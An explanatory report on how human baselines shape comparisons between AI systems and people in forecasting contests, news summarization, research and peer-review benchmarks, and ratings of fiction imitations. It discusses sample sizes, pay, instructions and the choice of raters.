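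A frozen human baseline is a fair record of what those people achieved, but it is a poor guide to what people can do now, especially since they have better tools. Top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, as de Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

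Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. It cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. The objection is weakened by the fact that ForecastBench scores the median of 39 people, which already captures part of a group's advantage. But unlike taking a median, discussion can reduce each person's error by letting people share what they know, and it may correct a bias they share. It also tends to make their views more similar, which raises the correlation between their errors and leaves less for pooling to cancel. The trials suggest that the benefits of discussion usually outweigh this drawback.

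Good Judgment argues that many market questions are in effect dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, on which there is little data. In its client work, it hasn't found language models as good as superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small.

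There is some independent evidence that the type of question matters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these.

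Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the parity announcement, in a survey the institute published in February 2026. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033) predicted. But many of them thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who noted that AI developers get a new attempt every two weeks and that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The superforecasters had only one attempt, so their score was not the best of several.

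### Market prices as a baseline

Good Judgment's most serious objection concerns copying. The July announcement didn't mention that GPT-4.5 had nearly reproduced the market prices in its prompt, and Good Judgment asked whether the new leaders were doing something similar. A market price combines the judgments of everyone who has traded on the question, so a system that repeats it gets the crowd's accuracy without doing any forecasting.

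The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On market questions, therefore, the useful comparison is between each side and the price. Dominus made that comparison for 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, using a total of 423,396 forecasts. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

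ForecastBench measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. This makes the comparison slightly harsher than Dominus suggests in describing it as one with the price that participants were shown. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Some entries that lost to the newer price may therefore have improved on the one in their prompt.

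Dominus also calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the older price unchanged. ForecastBench now reports a "Brier Index", on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| *Copy of the price shown* | *70.9* |
| Institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
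| Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

Almost all of the apparent skill of the institute's own models came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored well above that level, so neither can have been merely repeating the older price. A system could have looked up a newer price, but even copying that would have scored only about 72.3.

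Without the correction for 527 tests, both were also significantly better than the newer price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it scored highest on largely the same data.

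The one-point lead that made news in July is much smaller. In adjusted Brier scores, Cassi's system was 0.022 better than the market, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters were 0.017 better than the market, with nearly the same interval, from about 0.002 to 0.035.

Dominus also found that the frozen baseline's published score changes over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index includes the average difficulty of all market questions resolved so far, and that average had risen by more than a third. An AI score from August is therefore not comparable with a human score from April, even though both come from the same leaderboard.

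The mix of questions could also bias the comparison. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves forecasters little room to improve on it, and forecasters tend to do best relative to the market when it is least certain. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an unusual mix and found almost no effect. The correction would have increased their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

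Other evidence that superforecasters can improve on a market comes from small samples. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve makes about eight a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen.

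Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters across 16 US Senate races in November 2026, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices. Good Judgment did the scoring itself while one race was still undecided, though its lead didn't depend on that race. National swings affect many races at once, so 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions would.

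The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint about the frozen baseline. The Institute does not appear to have published any results by early December. When Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", the ForecastBench evidence was still the July announcement.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

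Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week. Its FutureEval contests pit ten professional forecasters ("Pros") against AI systems ("bots") built by companies, hobbyists and Metaculus itself. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their forecasting records and how clearly they explain their reasoning.

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Bots could not see the Pros' forecasts and submitted their own in the last hour and a half. These conditions address several of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench, although all the questions resolve within a few months.

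To compare the two sides, Metaculus turns each into a team. The Pro team is all ten Pros. The bot team is the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't earn its place through luck on the questions that decide the match. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's score on a question is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

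where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie. If the Pros gave 70% to the right answer, a Pro lead of 20 points would mean that the bots gave it about 57%, and a lead of 0.26 points that they gave it 69.8%.

| Season | Pro team's average lead, in points per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
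| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 (calculated from the p-value) |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead over the bots. In its July 2026 reply, Good Judgment still cited these contests as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin". The spring results came out that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). In the summer contest, the lead was down to 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The change between spring and summer was too small to be statistically significant.

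### How one contest supports several headlines

The summer results look quite different depending on who faces whom.

| Comparison, summer 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten Pros pooled against the top ten bots pooled | Pros ahead by 0.26 points |
| Ten Pros pooled against all 274 bots pooled | Pros ahead by 12.08 points |
| Each Pro against each bot | Four Pros ahead of every bot |
| Top ten individual places | Six Pros and four bots |

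From these results, a newspaper could correctly report that AI had matched professional forecasters, that the four best forecasters were all human, or that most of the Pros had lost to at least one bot. The individual ranking had also changed quickly since spring, when Pros took nine of the top ten places.

Even the comparison between teams can depend on the measure and the type of question. In spring, the Pro team did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, but its average lead was small because the bots tended to win by more. The bots were ahead by 3.47 points on numeric questions, such as the average price of petrol in April, and behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

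Pooling helps explain how the best individual forecasters can be human even when the human and bot teams perform about equally. The Pros could read one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already reflected some of the group's knowledge, and their remaining errors were probably similar. Developers built the bots separately, and the bots couldn't consult one another. Suppose a Pro's error variance is 0.025 and the correlation between Pros' errors is 0.9, while a bot's error variance is 0.05 and the correlation between bots' errors is 0.4. An individual bot's expected squared error would be twice a Pro's. But by the pooling formula, the expected squared errors of ten pooled Pros and ten pooled bots would be nearly equal, at 0.0228 and 0.0230.

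These figures are invented, but the spring contest showed that pooling helped the bots. The best single bot trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, while pools of two to ten bots trailed by only about 2. Larger pools did worse until the results levelled off at around 50 bots. The formula assumes equally good forecasters, but the larger pools included weaker bots from further down the ranking. The same problem explains the 12-point defeat of all 274 bots in summer. "The median AI forecast" can therefore be a strong opponent or a weak one, depending on which systems are in the pool.

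Many single bots also pool several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots typically make five forecasts with the same prompt and submit a combination of them. The open-source nostreambot normally takes the median of several leading models' forecasts. Most winning bots combine multiple forecasts, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval*. Comparing one person with one bot may therefore be closer to comparing one person with a small group.

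Luck has a large effect on who finishes near the top of an open tournament with many entrants and few questions. In the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, whose colleagues' bot had come third in the spring, compared such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

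Whether a single bot should be compared with one person or many depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to test whether a model reasons as well as a person, giving the model five attempts and the person one is unfair to the person. For someone who needs a forecast, the relevant comparison is with the alternative they would otherwise use, however many model runs the forecast took. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions of general interest. For many decisions the realistic alternative is one analyst, and an AI system could beat that analyst but still lose to the median of 39 superforecasters.

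## How good the human work was

The forecasters on ForecastBench and Metaculus were trying to do the same job as the AI systems, which isn't true of every human baseline. A "human-written" text may be a line that a program copied from a news website, a paragraph that a crowd worker rushed, or the best work of a well-paid expert. The difference matters in news summarization, where two 2023 studies compared language models with very different human summaries and came to different conclusions.

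### Summaries copied from news websites

For years, researchers tested summarization programs on two large collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Each article comes with a human-written summary, called the reference, that serves as the standard of comparison. The CNN/DailyMail references are the bullet-point highlights that the two websites published with their articles, and the XSum references are the bolded opening lines of BBC news articles. Nobody wrote these summaries for research, but reusing them let researchers collect hundreds of thousands of examples.

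Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate the human-written reference summaries alongside summaries by ten language models. Three workers rated each summary on whether it was faithful to the article (yes or no) and how coherent and relevant it was (1 to 5). They judged the CNN/DailyMail references faithful 84% of the time and the XSum references only 37% of the time. The best model, Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got 99% and 97%. Most of the automatic systems beat the references on all three qualities.

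The references did badly partly because their writers had a different job. The *Daily Mail*'s highlights for an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag began with a "rare tote" and didn't name the brand until the last sentence. That is harmless in bullet points next to the article, but confusing in a paragraph that has to stand alone. XSum uses the bolded opening of a BBC article as the summary, and the standard version of the collection removes that opening from the article. If the opening names a person whom the rest of the article doesn't mention, a rater who sees only the rest will find no support for the name and may mark the journalist's accurate sentence as unfaithful.

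Poor references also affect how machines perform and how they are scored. Developers had trained earlier summarization systems to imitate these references, and two of those systems scored only 57% and 58% for faithfulness on XSum. When Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. Researchers also used the references to score summaries automatically, with measures such as ROUGE-L, which rewards wording that matches the reference. On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful, with a rank correlation of −0.27. The correlation became much more positive when Zhang and colleagues replaced the references with better human summaries.

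### Freelance writers as a better baseline

To get those better summaries, they hired six writers through the freelance platform Upwork. The writers had experience with blog posts, product descriptions or introductions for web pages, and had done best in a trial round of five articles. Three writers summarized each of 100 articles in around 50 words, as if for a newsletter updating readers on the news. Crowd workers then rated a random 100 of these summaries on the same scales as before.

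| Source of the summaries | Judged faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

(These are the paper's own combined figures for the two collections. For the reference texts, they differ slightly from a simple average.)

Two human baselines make it possible to split the model's lead over the references into two parts. If A is the model's score, W the writers' and R the references', then

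$$A - R = (A - W) + (W - R)$$

On relevance, the model scored 0.95 points higher than the references and 0.14 higher than the writers, who themselves scored 0.81 higher than the references. About 85% of the model's apparent lead over people was therefore a difference between two sets of human writing. On coherence, the model scored 0.67 points higher than the references but 0.13 lower than the writers, so changing the baseline reverses the result.

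The small differences between the model's ratings and the writers' shouldn't be given much weight, because the model's came from an earlier round when it was told to write one sentence for XSum articles and three for the others, rather than 50 words. For a direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths. The model kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words, and its summaries averaged 52 words, against 53 for the writers'. Six raters then each compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the model, and overall they preferred the two sources equally.

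Despite that tie, some raters consistently favoured the model's summaries and others the writers', so their agreement on which summary in each pair was better was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). The two styles were easy to tell apart because the model often copied whole sentences from the article, while the writers rephrased. One rater, who had also been one of the writers, rephrased a great deal when writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time.

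### "Summarization is (Almost) Dead"

Later the same year, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, found a much clearer preference for machine summaries. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. Each task had 50 items, newer than the models' training data, and two graduate students compared the summaries two at a time. On every task, the students preferred the language models' summaries to the human ones.

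Pu and colleagues collected the human summaries in the same way as the older datasets, rather than commissioning them. The references for single news articles therefore came from sources such as the *Daily Mail* website, like the references that were rated so poorly in the earlier study. For the Chinese task, they ran the English references through Google Translate and had a graduate student in linguistics correct the result, so the "human" references for that task were partly machine-translated.

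They also had people count the sentences with hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the source or have no basis in it.

| Task (50 summaries each) | GPT-4 | Human references |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 |
| English news into Chinese | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogues | 5 | 15 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 |

The references had 151 such sentences and GPT-4's summaries had 43. But 108 of the 151 came from two tasks, summarizing groups of articles and summarizing computer code. On the other three tasks the totals were closer, 43 for the references and 29 for GPT-4. Most of the human errors in those first two tasks (73% and 89%) were statements that didn't appear in the source, rather than ones that contradicted it. Such a statement can still be true if the writer knew something about the subject that the source didn't include.

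Pu and colleagues argued that about 70% of recent research on summarization had become pointless, though they described their title claim as provocative. They also called for new reference summaries by human experts. Their results show that 2023 models wrote better summaries than the ones researchers had been using as a standard. GPT-4 might well have beaten commissioned writers too, since the older Instruct Davinci had already tied with them, but Pu and colleagues didn't test this.

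### Working conditions

The freelancers got better ratings than the website editors, but the two groups differed in skill, instructions and time. Each of these can change a human baseline, so the better ratings can't be attributed to any one of them.

Time and pay vary most. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a summary would take 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4 for each, or $16 to $20 an hour. *TasteVal*, the October 2026 benchmark of judgement about experiments, used a human baseline of researchers who worked for a median of 67 hours on a task, and it values their time at $119 an hour. The form of payment also matters, since a flat fee per article encourages writers to finish quickly, while a bonus for a high score encourages care.

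Some tasks make little sense without tools. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems on professional work, let the lawyers in its 2025 legal research test use digital search tools. Lawyers don't normally answer research questions from memory, so without those tools the test would have measured their recall. Whether to allow AI assistance is a harder question. The human score is partly the AI's if people use it, as in *AppSci-Bench*, but banning it means testing people in a way they work less and less often.

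Instructions determine whether people are trying to do what the raters will score. The *Daily Mail*'s editors had no guidance like that which Zhang and colleagues gave their writers. Zhang and colleagues found in a pilot that limiting the number of sentences led to summaries of very different lengths, so they set a word target instead. They also chose their writers for faithfulness, coherence and relevance, which the raters would later score.

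People also need practice with an unfamiliar test. In *TasteVal*, they had to describe each proposed experiment to an AI coding agent, and a monitoring program rejected proposals that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected an average of 5.6 of about 49 proposals per human attempt, compared with 0.5 of about 24 per attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The human rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, so people were still learning the format during the test. However, rejected proposals didn't use any of their computing budget, and *TasteVal* doesn't treat the rejections as clear evidence that the setup held people back.

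The last condition is selection, which can happen before or after the work. Zhang and colleagues chose the best candidates and then used all of their summaries. *TasteVal* had an average of three people attempt each of its eight tasks and kept only the best attempt at each, but it averaged the models' results over about six attempts per task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

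### What studies disclose about their human baselines

Readers can allow for these conditions only if a study describes them, and many don't. In *Position*, a paper on the need for better human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and applied it to 115 baselines in published evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons, although developers often claim "super-human" performance based on such comparisons.

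*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists several faults in human baselines, citing Wei and colleagues. Many baselines use samples too small to give a stable estimate. Some researchers shorten the test for human participants to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare. Others report a model as "above human average" without saying how skilled those humans were.

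The standard asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and resources, and how much time they had. For full marks, the report must also describe how the developer motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why. In one of the standard's invented examples of good reporting, 15 experts have up to eight hours, earn $200 an hour plus a bonus based on their score, and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question.

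*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline. A low baseline would make a model look impressive in a product announcement, but in a safety test it would make the model look more dangerous than it is, because developers often treat expert-level performance as a warning sign.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three.

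Reed and colleagues point out that even that comparison was flawed. On the virology test, Gemini had to pick one correct answer from a list, while the experts had taken a harder version that required finding all the correct answers. The format makes a large difference. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, and its predecessor o1 scored 59% and 35%. A model could therefore appear to beat the experts simply because it took the easier version.

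### Researchers who studied the field first

*TasteVal* comes closer to showing what people can do under favourable conditions. Its participants had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. After their paid reading period, each wrote a short literature review before starting the task. People and models then worked under the same rules, with up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. The same AI agent wrote all the code, so the test measured how well they chose and interpreted experiments rather than their programming skill.

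Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. *TasteVal* mainly measures the computing time needed to reach a given score, and on that measure Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its advantage in final results was smaller. It averaged 1.14 (interval 1.01 to 1.31) on a scale where a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also scored above 1 on both measures, but their intervals included 1.

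Comparing models with the best expert attempt, rather than a typical one, probably delayed that result. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the typical expert attempt was half as efficient as the best one, models would have passed it about three months earlier. The human attempts varied widely, so the difference between typical and best was probably substantial.

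The tasks still favour machines in some respects. Each has a quick and reliable score, and none requires working with other people or deciding which problem is worth studying. When *TasteVal* withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. Nobody has tested how much efficiency the human experts would lose under the same change.

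### Well-paid peer reviewers

Journal referees usually work unpaid and often in a hurry, so a comparison with them is weak evidence of how well experts can review a paper. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used a stronger baseline. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service developed by Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science to give academics comments on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who read the whole manuscript without knowing who wrote it and write at least a page and a half to two pages of suggestions. Reviewers are well paid and know that good work is likely to bring another assignment.

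Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The study covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones, judging each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area, and made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews.

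The main comparison used only the two reviews, without the paper. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it also had the full manuscript. An AI judge may favour AI prose, so three former editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written. They preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, though ten pairs is a small sample.

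The conditions weren't quite equal. Human reviewers could consult supplementary files that the model didn't have, but its training data may have included published versions of some papers, a possibility King and Worthington tested for. They didn't measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers.

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, which had mixed results. For 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. So AI did worse than *BMJ Open*'s reviewers but better than rapidPeer's, who were hand-picked and well paid. The studies used different models, papers and measures, and these differences can evidently affect the result more than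 the quality of the human reviewers does.

Well-paid experts also disagree with one another. Pacchiardi and Zhang (2026) compared six models' evaluations of economics and social-science papers with paid expert reviews from The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform. They treated the experts' ratings as high-quality but noisy, and found that on several criteria the best models often came close to the limit set by disagreement among the experts. Most papers in the rapidPeer study had only one human review, so those comparisons depended on a single expert's view.

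### Whether best effort is the right comparison

An obvious objection to these stronger baselines is that hardly anyone works this way. Most journals don't pay their referees, and most researchers don't get a paid reading period before they begin a project. A journal editor considering AI needs to know whether its reports are better than the ones the journal actually receives, which can be late or superficial, or miss major errors.

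The objection has less force when the AI wins. A model that beats people who had time, money and clear instructions would almost certainly beat the same people in a hurry on the same measure. But a model that does worse than well-paid experts may still do better than the rushed work it would replace. Losing to a weak baseline is strong evidence against a model, but beating one proves little, which is why the win over the *Daily Mail*'s highlights showed so little about how the model compares with human writers in general.

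Those highlights also show that ordinary work isn't automatically a fair comparison. They were representative of what the website's staff produced, but the staff weren't writing self-contained summaries. A representative baseline has to come from people doing the same job as the AI under their usual conditions. Peer review, for example, involves at least two jobs, improving papers and deciding which to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, regards the Harvard study as a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, and argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. The rapidPeer instructions told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the study tested only the job of improving papers.

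Comparing AI with humans at maximum effort also requires deciding how much effort the AI should get. An average attempt by a human expert in *TasteVal* cost $9,123, including computing time, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one human attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. A comparison at equal cost would therefore favour the model more than the published one does.

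Where researchers can afford it, measuring both ordinary and best-effort work is more useful than measuring only one. Suppose a journal's usual referee reports score 5 out of 10, an AI's reports score 6, and the same referees score 7 when the journal pays them and gives them enough time. The AI's reports would be better than the ones the journal gets now but worse than the ones its referees could write. The editor could then weigh the cost of paying the referees against the quality lost by using the AI.

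## Expert and lay raters of fiction

Fiction gives raters much less to check than a research paper does, and people trained in writing often want different things from a story than people who read for pleasure. The choice of raters can therefore determine whether the same AI text is judged worse than human work, equal to it or better.

### One set of excerpts, two groups of readers

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of excerpts to expert and lay readers. They asked 28 writers to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were current or former students of leading US creative-writing programmes. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account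 of what the new excerpt should contain. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, then paired each human excerpt with an AI excerpt imitating the same author.

The 28 writers also served as expert raters, though they never judged their own work. The lay raters were 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Raters chose the better-written of two excerpts without knowing where either came from. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. Three expert raters and 19 lay raters judged each pair.

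For a second comparison, the researchers chose 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. Raters compared one excerpt from each model with all three human imitations of that author.

| AI text | Question | Readers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Trained | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 0.41 |
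| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | Trained | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Trained | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | Trained | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% | 0.26 |

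The first four rows support three different conclusions about the same AI excerpts. Trained readers judged them clearly below human level, while general readers judged them equal to the human excerpts on style and better on quality.

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the win rates because of how they are built. Each one divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. Since one excerpt wins whenever the other loses, the second odds are the inverse of the first, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

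$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 sounds as if trained readers chose the human excerpt eight times as often as the AI one, and the paper does call it roughly an eightfold preference. But it corresponds to a win rate of 27% for the AI, so they chose the human excerpt a little less than three times as often. (The win rates for prompted text are approximate conversions by this formula. Those for fine-tuned text are the paper's own estimates, which the formula reproduces.)

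### What fine-tuning changed

After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained readers switched to preferring its excerpts on both questions, though on quality by only 58% to 42%. General readers had already preferred the AI's writing, and their preference grew.

The two comparisons differ in more than the training. The second left out the dead authors, used only GPT-4o and rested on just 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. But the AI's advantage held for most of the authors. With both groups of readers combined, the AI won more than half of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21.

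One reason for the change may be that fine-tuning removed habits that trained readers dislike. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were least likely to choose the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written, while general readers' choices were much less closely related to those scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and trained readers' choices among the prompted excerpts, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

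### The reasons readers gave

Every reader had to explain each choice in a few sentences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed these explanations from the same 28 experts and a smaller lay group of 131.

Lay raters mostly praised writing that "flows well" or is "easier to follow". When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, although very long sentences are one of Wallace's trademarks.

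The experts wrote an average of 126 words, compared with 79 for the lay raters, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the characters wanted and how the imagery served the theme, and they marked down repetition and overwriting. Two experts independently criticized the same over-explaining in an imitation of Annie Ernaux.

In one pair of excerpts, an expert admired one for its idiosyncratic voice, full of internet slang that suited its main character. A lay rater found the same excerpt's conversational style hard to follow, had to reread it, and chose the other, plainer one.

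Expert and lay raters can also make the same choice for different reasons. For an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay rater both preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpt to the human one. The expert cited the rhythm of a series of short parallel clauses, while the lay rater cited an image about a berry that they found beautiful.

Some of the difference may come from pay rather than taste. General readers earned about $15 an hour, according to the main paper, while experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons and $100 for ten style comparisons. Better pay could lead raters to read more carefully as well as write longer explanations.

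The experts also didn't always apply the standards they believed in. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them afterwards and revealed which excerpts were AI-generated. One expert then worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and chosen the easier text over the more original one.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier studies comparing human and AI writing reached contradictory results. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares six of them by who wrote the human texts and who judged them.

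| Texts | AI writer | Human writers | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | A small fine-tuned model | Average writers | Business students | AI better |
| Poems | ChatGPT 3.5 | Ten famous poets | Non-expert readers | AI better |
| Stories from one prompt | 12 language models | Writing students | Writing students | About equal |
| Short stories | Language models | Average writers | A language model | Equal |
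| Stories from *New Yorker* plots | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* authors | Literary experts | Humans better |
| Film synopses | GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | Literary experts | Humans better |

AI wins with ordinary readers and loses with experts, but the human writers it was compared with also differed. Both groups of experts compared AI with professionals, while the business students compared it with average writers. Based on those rows alone, AI could have lost either because the raters were stricter or because the human work was better. The 2025 experiment with imitations avoids this problem because both groups of readers judged the same pairs.

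The poems are the one case in the table where ordinary readers compared AI with top writers. Porter and Machery, at the University of Pittsburgh, used poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of those poets. Creamer reported in *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans* that readers preferred the AI's poems. They were also more likely to judge the AI's poems to be human work than they were the poets' own.

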